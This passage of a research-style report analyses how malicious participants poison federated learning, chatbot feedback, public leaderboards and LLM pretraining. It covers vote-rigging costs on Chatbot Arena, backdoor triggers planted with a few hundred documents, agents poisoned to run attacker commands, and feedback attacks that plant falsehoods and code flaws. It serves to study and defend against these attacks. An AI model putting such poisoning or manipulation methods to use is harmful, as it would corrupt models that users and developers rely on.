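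Hospitals and banks have more to lose than individual users. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is impractical among such institutions, because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay there throughout training. In large thefts of company data, by contrast, the thief can copy the data quickly and leave without changing anything. Collusion among the institutions would require several of them to risk breaking their contracts, and *XFED* also describes it as unrealistic.

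Bad data can still reach an institution from its customers or patients. Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated this in a group of 50 institutions, with the malicious customers either spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The attacks had no noticeable effect in either case, even with plain averaging. Smaller groups have less protection because each member is a larger share of the total. In the groups of four to six hospitals described earlier, one hijacked hospital would be 17% to 25% of the participants, which is within the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss as unrealistic for phones. Two or three hijacked hospitals would make up at least half.

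Open training runs are hard to classify. Participants need expensive hardware, which keeps out casual saboteurs, but an average round of the 72-billion-parameter run used only about 17 submissions, so four attackers would have supplied nearly a quarter of them. With so few participants, the outcome depends on who they are, and a general belief that most people are honest is of little use.

None of the figures above measures how many people who give chatbot feedback are malicious, which is the most important gap because developers already train on that feedback. Estimates for phone keyboards do not apply, since a thumbs-up click requires an account but not a hijacked phone, and Facebook's 5% reflects Facebook's own enforcement. It is plausible that most people who rate a chatbot's answers mean well, and that few have tried to manipulate the ratings so far because an outsider cannot easily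 tell whether a click will affect the next model. That could change if companies come to believe that ratings decide which products a chatbot recommends, as spammers came to believe that links on Digg would raise their sites in Google's results.

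## From a benign population to a benign set of training inputs

The argument's fifth premise is that the inputs used for training are representative of the user population. Robust rules need an honest majority among the inputs they combine, and even a reliable count of malicious users would not establish that. A platform can lose this majority if attackers contribute more often than other users, if random sampling happens to select too many of them, or if few honest people contribute on a particular topic.

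### Attackers who contribute more often

The effective malicious share is the malicious fraction of the inputs that training uses. If f of a platform's N users are malicious, and malicious and honest users contribute at rates p_B and p_H, Maric and Abbas give the expected share as

f·p_B / (f·p_B + (N − f)·p_H).

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 1% of them malicious. All 10,000 malicious users rate an answer, but only 9,900 of the 990,000 honest users (1%) do. The malicious users then supply 50.3% of the ratings, although 99% of users are honest.

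The table shows what share of users must be malicious for attackers to supply half of the inputs, if every attacker contributes and nobody contributes more than once.

| Honest users who contribute | Malicious share of users that supplies half of the inputs |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 20% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% |

Low rates are plausible for chatbots, because most people who get a satisfactory answer have no reason to leave feedback. But outsiders usually cannot measure the rate, so they cannot tell which row of the table applies to a given chatbot.

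Attackers can also contribute repeatedly. In the example, 100 attackers who each rated 100 answers would match the ratings of all the honest users while making up only 0.01% of the platform. A small group can gain similar influence in federated learning if the server gives more weight to participants with more data. In experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues, each poisoner had roughly 1,000 times as much data as an honest participant. With that advantage, attackers who made up 0.1% of participants would have half of the total weight. A median that counts each participant once avoids this problem, but it doesn't limit the influence attackers gain by joining more rounds than honest participants do.

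Maric and Abbas point out that attackers can also time their participation, avoiding busy rounds and joining when few honest participants are available. Suppose 1,000 honest phones are online at noon and 40 at four in the morning. Fifty attackers would make up about 5% of participants at noon and about 56% at four.

### Unlucky rounds

Many federated learning services draw a random group of participants for each round. Even if attackers are no more active than anyone else, some groups will contain too many attackers.

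Suppose 10% of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten participants. The chance that exactly five are malicious is the number of ways to choose five out of ten, which is 252, times 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵. That comes to 0.149%. Adding the chances for six or more gives 0.16%. If rounds are independent, the chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is

1 − (1 − 0.0016)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 80%.

With 50 participants per round, the chance that at least half are malicious falls to about one in a trillion. The table shows the chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 rounds.

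| Malicious share of population | 10 per round | 20 per round | 50 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.002% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 20% | almost 100% | 93% | 0.2% |
| 30% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 91% |

Larger rounds therefore greatly reduce the risk of drawing too many malicious updates by chance, unless the malicious share is already high. This risk is small for a phone service that combines thousands of updates at a time.

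These figures assume a rule that tolerates any malicious share below half. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, can tolerate only three attackers among ten participants. With 10% of the population malicious, about 1.3% of rounds would contain four or more attackers, eight times as many as would contain five or more. If disagreement among honest participants lowered another rule's limit to a third, that rule would fail in the same rounds.

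A small error in the limit can change the result substantially. Valadi and colleagues considered a server that draws 30 participants per round from a population that is 10% malicious, and concluded that attackers would very probably exceed a limit of 40% at some point in 25,000 rounds. However, their sum starts at nine attackers, which is 30% of the round. If the sum includes only rounds with more than 40% attackers, the chance of at least one such round in 25,000 is about 6%.

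Maric and Abbas study the more general case in which the size of each round also varies, as happens when phones lose their connection or satellites pass out of range. They simulated 200 participants, 15% of them malicious. The rule they used tolerates up to about a third of a round being malicious, so one attacker is enough to reach the limit in a round of three. When each participant had a 2% chance of joining, so that rounds had four participants on average, attackers reached the limit in over 21% of rounds.

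They also tested how much damage this does. For 300 rounds, attackers reversed the direction of their updates while the server took the median of each parameter. With about 60 participants per round, the squared error fell below 0.001, but with about six it stayed near 0.01. The attackers may not have caused the whole difference, because a median of six values is noisier than a median of 60 even when all the values are honest.

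### Surviving an occasional malicious round

One remedy is for the server to skip rounds with too few participants. When Maric and Abbas set a minimum of eight, the sudden jumps in error disappeared, but training slowed because the server discarded most rounds. Training regained its speed when the server instead kept updates until it had eight. Eight is still a low minimum if 15% of the population is malicious, since about 2% of randomly drawn groups of that size would be at least half malicious. The simulations were small and do not show that the method would work for a large neural network.

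Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, take a different approach and limit what even an entirely malicious round can do. In most rounds, their method works like this:

1. The server keeps a running estimate of the direction in which the model should move.
2. It draws a few participants at random, and each reports how its own gradient has changed since the model last moved.
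3. The server shortens any report longer than a limit, which is proportional to the distance the model has just moved.
4. It combines the shortened reports with a robust rule and adds the result to its estimate.

A round in which every participant is malicious can therefore shift the estimate only by a bounded amount. As the model converges, its steps get shorter, and so does the longest report an attacker can submit.

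The guarantee requires that fewer than half of all participants are malicious, that honest participants' gradients do not differ too much, and that those gradients change gradually as the model changes. The server must also pick participants uniformly at random and occasionally hold a much larger round, in which participants send full gradients. This round must be large enough for the robust rule to work even if the server draws every attacker. With 10,000 attackers among a million users and a rule that tolerates 40% attackers, it would need 25,000 participants. The server may also have to take smaller steps, which slows training.

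In one experiment, Malinovsky and colleagues used 15 honest participants and five attackers, and the server drew four of the 20 per round. The attackers behaved honestly until they formed a majority of those drawn, which would happen in about 3% of rounds, and then pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model reached the correct solution with the length limit but never got away from the start without it. Every participant had the same data, which made this test easier. The limit also protected training from this attack in a harder test on handwritten digits, where each participant had different data, although the researchers had not proved that it would.

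The condition of uniform random drawing matters most for an open platform. A server can meet it if it picks from a list of available devices and attackers are no more available than anyone else. A chatbot that learns from whoever clicks a button does not meet it, because its raters select themselves. Shortening individual reports protects against an occasional bad draw, but not against attackers who supply most of the inputs round after round.

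### How few votes move a public ranking

Votes can also be plentiful on a platform as a whole but scarce on a particular item. Public leaderboards for language models have produced the most detailed evidence. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site combines the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every language model a score. A model with score a should beat one with score b with probability

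1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

A leaderboard only ranks finished models. But developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models from preference feedback, so its weaknesses matter for training too.

To promote a model, an attacker must first recognise its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with Chatbot Arena's developers, found that a simple classifier based on word counts could do this with over 95% accuracy for most models. The researchers then started from about 1.7 million real votes and simulated an attacker who votes for the target model whenever it appears.

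| Change in the target's rank | Votes the target already had | Malicious votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 20,071 | 696 |
| 5th to 1st | 47,703 | 3,127 |
| 129th to 125th | 2,443 | 381 |

The 3,127 votes that took a model from fifth to first were about 0.2% of all votes on the site, but 6% of the votes involving that model. The malicious share was therefore about 30 times higher among that model's votes than across the site. That minority was enough because the leading models were so close. Moving models near the bottom took fewer votes, partly because they already had fewer.

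An attacker can also use comparisons in which the target does not appear. All scores are fitted together, so a vote against the model just above the target lowers that model's score and helps the target overtake it. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on historical votes. With 20,000 malicious votes, just over 1% of the total, targets rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted strategically only on comparisons that included the target. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

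In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes, similar in size to LMArena's specialised leaderboards. Changing under 2% of the votes could raise many models by two or three places. The number of votes an attacker needs grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard, so a larger leaderboard does not withstand a larger share of malicious votes.

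In their most troubling result, an attacker can raise a target model's rank without casting false votes, by choosing prompts on which it does well and voting for whichever answer is better. Adding up to 10,000 comparisons in Hungarian moved one model from 33rd place to 18th, and comparisons in Croatian moved another from 38th to 23rd. As few as 500 added comparisons changed some ranks. Every vote could be an honest judgement, so a check on voters' sincerity would find nothing wrong, even though the set of prompts no longer resembled what ordinary users ask. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers copied existing comparisons and accepted languages with as few as 20 of them, so a model's apparent strength in a language may sometimes have been luck.

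Even fewer votes can decide a close race. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of a Chatbot Arena dataset, changed the top-ranked model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) used a different method on 57,477 votes and found that removing five votes, reversing three, or adding nine changed the top-ranked model.

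These tests measure worst-case fragility. The researchers had the complete data and could pick the most influential votes. Random changes hardly affected the ranking. Two models separated by so few votes are practically tied, and swapping their ranks does little harm. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which required the new leader to be ahead by more than the statistical uncertainty. Passing it took 13 times as many changes on average.

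The rankings from MT-bench, a benchmark with expert raters and carefully designed prompts, were much more stable. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change which model ranked first. Huang and colleagues think the experts and prompts probably explain this stability, though a wider gap between the top models would have the same effect.

### What the leaderboard's operators changed

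All of these attacks were simulations, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena's developers said they knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. The site already limited how fast visitors could vote, screened for bots and suspicious users, and discarded votes where an answer revealed the model's name. After researchers reported the weakness in August 2024, the developers also began to add logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to distinguish people from bots.

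*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for the cost of an attack:

⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector.

Here N is the number of actions the attacker needs, m is the number each account may take, and the three costs are for an account, an action and the classifier that recognises the target. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With no defences, the $440 classifier made up almost the whole cost.

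Limiting the number of prompts per account adds little protection if accounts are cheap. In the simulation, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 206,000 prompts, because the target seldom appeared. If each account could send 100 prompts, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, which would cost $206 at the British price of ten cents per phone verification. Making each action expensive looks more effective. If the site ignored repeated prompts, the attacker would have to train a new classifier for each prompt, at an estimated $2.20 apiece, or about $453,000. But Min and colleagues showed that one classifier can recognise models from their answers to prompts it has never seen, so this defence may add much less than that to the cost.

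Detecting malicious voters is no easier. An operator can look for accounts with unusual voting patterns, but attackers can vote in line with the public ranking whenever their target model is absent. Operators could publish a slightly altered ranking and watch for accounts that follow the alterations, but this would mislead everyone else. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who voted normally about 20% of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding votes that contradicted the existing scores. Even with a strict filter, the attacker gained at least six places, and such a filter would also discard sincere votes for an underrated model.

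### What a platform can measure and cap

A cap on inputs per account prevents a small group of very active attackers from outvoting everyone else. If the 10,000 attackers in the opening example each submitted 100 ratings, they would supply 99% of the total. A cap of one rating per account would reduce their share to 50.3%, which is still a majority. The platform could reduce it further by persuading more honest users to rate answers. If 20% of honest users rated an answer instead of 1%, the attackers' share would fall to 4.8%. An operator should therefore measure what fraction of its users give feedback, and how that varies by topic and time of day. But a cap per account does little against an attacker with many accounts.

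Setting a minimum round size needs a similar calculation. The operator can start from a pessimistic estimate of the malicious share and choose a size at which a bad round is unlikely to occur at any point in training. This works if the server draws participants at random. If participants decide when to join, attackers can fill the round, and waiting for more inputs may only give them more time to do so.

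For topics that few people rate, Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight, so that thousands of Hungarian prompts would together count as one group. This limits flooding but makes small groups more valuable to attackers. If 40 languages had equal weight, each would determine 2.5% of the result, and attackers could take over a language with 20 honest votes by casting 21 of their own. A platform could instead ignore groups with too few raters, but then the model would learn nothing from people who use rare languages or ask about unusual subjects.

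A chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so only one person can rate it, and honest raters have no chance to outvote a malicious one. The platform could instead show the same answer to several randomly chosen people and keep the majority verdict. If 10% of raters are malicious and all honest raters agree, attackers decide 10% of verdicts with one rater per answer, 2.8% with three, and 0.9% with five. But with five raters per answer, the same number of ratings covers only a fifth as many answers. The platform would also have to show private conversations to strangers or use only prompts written for the purpose.

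## What a malicious minority can do

The argument's last premise is that attackers who make up less than half of the participants can do little harm. This is largely true of untargeted poisoning. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that such attacks reduced accuracy in a large phone service by no more than about one percentage point if the server limits the size of updates. The premise holds much less well for targeted poisoning, which changes a model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker chooses. In one experiment, targeted poisoning succeeded even though clean text outnumbered poisoned text by about 600,000 to one.

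### Why rare inputs escape the majority's protection

An honest majority protects a model only on the kinds of input that its data covers. The guarantees for robust rules concern the model's average error on honest participants' data, so a model can meet them and still fail on rare inputs. Suppose a right answer counts as an error of 0 and a wrong one as 1, and a certain phrase appears in one honest example out of a million. If the model gives the attacker's answer whenever it sees the phrase, its average error rises by only 0.000001. A rule that guarantees an average error below 0.01 allows this. If the phrase never appears in honest data, the average does not change.

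A malicious minority can also shift a model's parameters during training, even if the server uses the median update for each parameter. Suppose 10% of participants are malicious and honest updates to one parameter have a standard deviation of 1. The attackers can then shift the median by 0.14 per round. If the parameter affects everyday answers, the error soon stops growing, because once the parameter is 0.14 too high, honest updates average −0.14 and cancel the attackers' push.

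Now suppose the parameter matters only when the rare phrase appears. Honest participants have no examples of the phrase, so their updates vary randomly around zero however far the parameter has moved. In each round the median stays close to the honest updates, as it is designed to, but it still moves the parameter 0.14 in the attackers' direction. After 100 rounds, the parameter has moved by 14.

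This is a simplified picture. If honest updates were all exactly zero, the median would be zero and the attack would fail, as in the earlier phone keyboard example. A real parameter also has many uses, so honest data usually counteract the attack a little.

### When 250 documents are enough

Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, a long first stage in which they learn to predict text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so it is an open platform too. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or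 500 poisoned documents in each training set. The larger models generally received more text, in proportion to their size.

The planted behaviour was narrow. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training text, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest model.

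Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern for two other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. They also trained a finished chatbot to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack's success.

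If this holds more widely, attracting more honest contributors gives a platform no extra protection against targeted attacks. Growth may even help attackers by giving them more places to submit the same number of examples. But gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger, and Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as "low-stakes". The experiments also stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they do not show that 250 documents would be enough for the largest models.

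### Does later training remove the poison?

Developers usually train a pretrained model further on selected examples before releasing it, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. This training could erase what an attacker has planted. Souly and colleagues did not test a realistic version of this stage, but they found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened the planted switch to German.

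In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted opinion survives further training. They trained models on text that included invented comments favouring one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1% of the text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Further training on clean instructions reduced the difference to 2.6 points. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, the difference fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4.

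Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, obtained a much more worrying result for agents that type commands on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the agent download and run an attacker's program, then put each model through three stages of clean training. One trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in normal text, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name. The table gives the percentage of test prompts for which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

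| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

For the largest model and the file path, the figure was 92.0% after the first clean stage and 92.7% after the last, so the later stages did not remove the behaviour. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on standard tests, so those tests would not have revealed the attack. Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is, because a 5% chance per try gives an 81% chance of at least one success. However, a widely used agent would meet the same trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success.

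This attack required far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents, and when Hu and colleagues used 2,500 with the rare string, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single training runs. A few hundred documents may therefore be enough to make a model produce gibberish, but not to make it produce a harmful command even after later training. Using 2,500 documents might work better with the file path, but Hu and colleagues did not try that.

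It is unclear why the planted command survived and the planted opinion mostly did not. Larger models kept more of the command but less of the opinion, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The opinion had no trigger, so it had to affect answers to ordinary questions. The wording of the poisoned documents also matters, since the 92.7% in the table fell to 3.2% when they were written in another style. Clean training after pretraining may remove poison, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

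### One user's votes

An attacker may not need to write any training text. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research studied an attacker who could only send prompts and vote on the answers. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes stated a chosen falsehood, then upvoted the falsehood when it appeared. The researchers simulated this on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on a second model of similar size. In the main tests, 200 of the 2,000 feedback examples came from the attacker.

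When the model had to choose between two answers, it picked a false statement about an invented animal, the "wag", 5% of the time before the attack and up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

Open-ended questions gave more mixed results. A few hundred votes were enough to make the model write code with a planted security flaw in 60% of its solutions. But when the researchers simply asked what a wag was, or asked about the financial news, it gave its original answers even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood 16% of the time.

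Adding honest feedback did little to dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes in unrelated directions ("largely orthogonal") and so cancels little of the effect. This hypothesis fits the account of rare inputs above, since thousands of votes on recipes and essays contain no information about wags.

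The set-up differs from a deployed chatbot in ways that help the attacker. One user supplied 10% of the feedback in the main tests and about 1% in the most diluted one, whereas an ordinary user of a large service supplies a tiny fraction of that. Every poisoned vote went into training, and nobody filtered the feedback. The training method also mattered, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative, the reported effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

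Even if a service accepted only one vote per account on any subject, an attacker could get 200 votes for about $20, at the British price of a phone verification. The most important question is whether 200 votes would still have an effect among millions, and Hillel and colleagues did not test that.

### How the effect grows with the poisoned share

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, measured how the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of preference data. They altered some of the preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Donald Trump or immigration, and added a trigger to the matching prompts. When they poisoned 3% of the data, the trigger raised the rate of mentions, averaged over the four subjects, by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant of 22 open models and by 82 in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not consistently safer.

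The researchers then varied the share from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve. For the model Llama-3-8b and the word "Tesla", it is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41,

where f is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoned share. The table gives the values this implies.

| Poisoned share of preference data | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
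| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about four. This curve suggests that poison has very little effect below 1%, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model. The curve is approximate. For the same word and another model, Qwen-1.5-14b, the corresponding formula predicts a frequency of 6.5% at a poison share of 3%, but the main experiment found an increase of about 65 percentage points.

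These results are consistent with the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Fu and colleagues kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and the share rose together, and their effects cannot be separated in this data.

The trigger made a large difference. In Llama-3-8b, with 3% of the data poisoned, "please" raised mentions of Tesla by 7 points and a smiley face raised them by 5, but "SUDO" raised them by 97. People often use "please" and smiley faces in ordinary prompts, so the model may have learned from the clean data to ignore them, but that data contained little or nothing about "SUDO". The pattern has exceptions, such as the everyday word "think", which raised mentions by 57 points, but it supports the idea that attackers succeed most easily where honest users have supplied no data.

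Other experiments also produced uneven results:

- In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of preference pairs made one model express a negative view of AI in 30% of triggered tests, but another in only 7%. The models had partly learned to prefer the attacker's answers without often writing such answers themselves.
- *SAFER* (2025) examined reward models. Reversing between 0.5% and 5% of carefully chosen preference labels damaged a reward model's judgement of safety, while its judgement of ordinary chat stayed about the same at some of these shares.
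- *Best-of-Venom* (2024) had earlier found that poisoned reward models strongly favoured the answers an attacker had planted.

The skill of honest participants can matter, as well as their number. In some forms of shared training, participants submit answers to the same question, and the model learns most from answers that score above the group's average. A poisoned answer that solves the task therefore has more influence when most honest answers fail. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) calculates that the effect of poisoned answers shrinks as honest participants improve. But when honest answers score 0.4 on average, as they may until late in training on a hard task, the effect is still strong even at low malicious shares.

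### Spoiling a rival's training data

A company has a motive to poison a competitor's model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) analyses a service that shows users several outputs, such as images, and trains its next model on the ones they pick. A rival company knows from its own customers what most people dislike, and hires some of the service's users to pick outputs of that kind.

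Suppose a share φ of users is malicious, and the current model produces output x with probability p(x). If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the next model produces x with probability

p(x) × [(1 − φ) × h(x)/h̄ + φ × m(x)/m̄].

Here h(x) and m(x) measure how strongly honest and malicious users favour x, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages over the current model's outputs.

Suppose the outputs are sharp and blurred photographs. Honest users are three times as likely to pick a sharp photo as a blurred one, and malicious users have the opposite preference. By this formula, the service will eventually produce only sharp photos if fewer than 25% of users are malicious. With 30% malicious users, it settles at 90% sharp photos, and with 40%, at 70%. If malicious users favour blurred photos by ten to one instead of three to one, the 25% limit falls to about 7%.

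Wei and Zhang prove more generally that if malicious users' choices tend to agree with honest users' tastes, the model keeps moving towards what honest users want. This guarantee disappears if the choices conflict with those tastes, and mixing genuine data into the training does not by itself restore it. They also designed attacks based on this principle and report that these worked on artificial and real datasets.

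Attackers need a much larger share in the photograph example than in the wag experiment, because honest users choose between the same sharp and blurred photos and vote against the attackers in every round. A rival with a small budget would do better to pick a subject that gets few votes on the service.

### Filtering, pooling and laboratory conditions

Providers filter their data before training, which should stop some attacks. Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments planted on web pages would get through the filters of one openly documented dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying these figures gives 0.13% of all pages, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. They consider this feasible with automated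 commenting, though they simulated the comments instead of posting them on real sites, some of which may block bots.

The filters rejected 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also 92.8% of pages with ordinary ones, so they were not detecting the poison. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training, which worked better than filtering against crude attacks. Rewriting removed the poison intended to produce gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

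Poisoned preferences can be just as hard to find. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested detectors on preference data for image generators. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, the detectors caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned pairs among 10,000, a developer would discard about 495 clean pairs to remove about nine poisoned ones at best.

Changing the training method did not help much either. Fu and colleagues tried a version of DPO designed to cope with wrong labels, which reduced the average damage from 30.0 points to 28.6. The best alternative they tried reduced it to 22.7. *The Alignment Illusion* points out that most such methods assume random mistakes, whereas an attacker's false labels are all wrong in the same direction.

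Pooling several people's ratings of the same answer looks more promising, but none of these experiments tested it. An attacker would then need a majority of the raters for that answer, so an honest majority would matter again. However, the honest raters would have to recognise the problem, and many would miss a security flaw in code that runs correctly. They would also have to see prompts containing the trigger, because the bad behaviour appears only after that unusual phrase.

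The language-model experiments also did not use a median or another robust rule to combine contributors' updates, so they show what a minority can do to ordinary training but not how much a robust rule would have helped. Using such a rule requires knowing who contributed what, and a developer who collects text from the web often doesn't know that.

Laboratory conditions favour the attacker in other ways. The researchers put the poison directly into the training data and could adjust an attack until it worked. An outsider may have to wait months for a new model to learn whether an attack worked. A provider could measure how much these differences matter on its own service. It could create 200 test accounts, have them vote for a harmless invented fact, and check whether a trial version of its next model repeats the fact.

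## What happens when attackers are the majority

A malicious minority does the most harm on rare inputs, where honest participants have little data to counter it, but a majority can do harm on every input because robust rules favour the larger group. In the earlier example, four attackers reported 1,000 and three honest participants reported 9, 10 and 11, so the median was 1,000. Krum, which picks the report closest to its neighbours, also picks 1,000, and a filter that discards the smaller group removes all three honest reports.

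Honest participants can have less influence under a robust rule such as the median than under a plain mean. If the four attackers report 12 instead of 1,000, the mean is about 11.1 but the median is 12. A limit on the size of updates can also fail when attackers are the majority. In the open run that trained a 72-billion-parameter model, the organisers scaled contributions relative to the median size. If most updates came from attackers who sent large ones, the median would be the size of an attacker's update.

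The damage can build up over several rounds. Suppose the right value for a parameter is 10, and a majority of attackers raises it by 5 per round. After one round the parameter is at 15, and honest participants send small updates to bring it back down. After ten rounds it is at 60, so their updates are much larger, and a filter for unusual updates is even more likely to reject them.

Attackers who coordinate can agree with each other more closely than honest participants do. The operator may therefore see only strong agreement and mistake it for a sign of health.

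### The hospital experiment

Tertulino and colleagues, whose system of credentials for hospitals was described earlier, measured how badly training fails. They took 546,028 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of patient records from one hospital system, and divided them among ten simulated hospitals that differed widely. In one division, the smallest hospital had 8,653 admissions and the largest 105,576, and death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. The model used seven facts, including age, insurance and the number of diagnoses, to predict whether a patient had died in hospital.

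The researchers scored the model by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A model that scores below 0.5 tends to give survivors the higher risk.

Training lasted 50 rounds, and between two and 15 fake hospitals joined in the tenth. The researchers tried three attacks:

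- Every fake hospital sent the same list of random numbers.
- Each fake hospital added its own random variation to that list.
- The fake hospitals trained normally on 5,000 real records each, but with the labels inverted, so that deaths counted as survivals and survivals as deaths.

The team set the number of fakes assumed by the trimmed mean and Krum to the actual number, or as close to it as each rule allowed. An operator would not normally know this number.

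Identical fake participants had little effect on the median while they were a minority. With five fakes among 15 participants, the median kept an AUC of 0.892, while plain averaging fell to 0.568. With ten fakes among 20, the median produced a model that gave every patient the same score, so its AUC was 0.500. The AUCs for Krum and the trimmed mean fell below 0.5.

Inverted labels did more damage. The table gives the AUC at the end of training.

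| Method | One-third fake | Half fake |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.741 | 0.250 |
| Median | 0.883 | 0.186 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.879 | 0.191 |
| Krum | 0.889 | 0.113 |
| Limit on update size | 0.737 | 0.202 |
| FoolsGold | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Identity check, then averaging | 0.872 | 0.873 |

Krum's AUC of 0.113 means that in about 89% of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the model gave the survivor the higher risk. Reversing the model's ranking would give an AUC of 0.887, almost the same as Krum's score when one-third of the hospitals were fake. The fake hospitals had therefore trained a model that was good at predicting survival instead of death. This illustrates the label-swapping argument, since the fakes followed the normal training procedure and no one could tell from the updates alone whose labels were right.

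When half of the participants were fake, the three robust rules did worse than plain averaging. The difference is clear for Krum, but for the median and trimmed mean it is not much larger than the variation between runs.

### Attacks that fail at one half

Maric and Abbas point out that a rule does not always fail completely when its threshold is exceeded, because the outcome also depends on what the attackers send and how honest updates vary. Some of the attacks on the simulated hospitals failed for these reasons. When ten fakes each added strong random variation, the median kept an AUC of 0.792, because the variations partly cancelled out. Krum kept 0.897, because the fakes' updates were far from one another and none had close neighbours. With weaker variation, Krum still scored about 0.89, but the median stayed at 0.500.

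When ten of the 20 updates were identical fakes, the limit on update size kept the AUC at 0.880 because the software used the smaller of the two middle sizes as the median, and that one came from a real hospital. With 15 fakes, the median came from a fake and the AUC fell to 0.435.

FoolsGold, which gives less weight to participants whose updates are similar, did not need an honest majority. When 15 of 25 participants were identical fakes, it gave the fakes no weight and kept an AUC of 0.888. But it failed when only five participants, a third of the total, were fake and their updates varied strongly. The real hospitals' updates were then more alike than the fakes' updates, because the hospitals were learning from similar patients, so FoolsGold reduced the hospitals' weight instead. The fakes' share of the weight rose from about a third when they joined to all of it by round 26, and the final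 AUC was 0.464.

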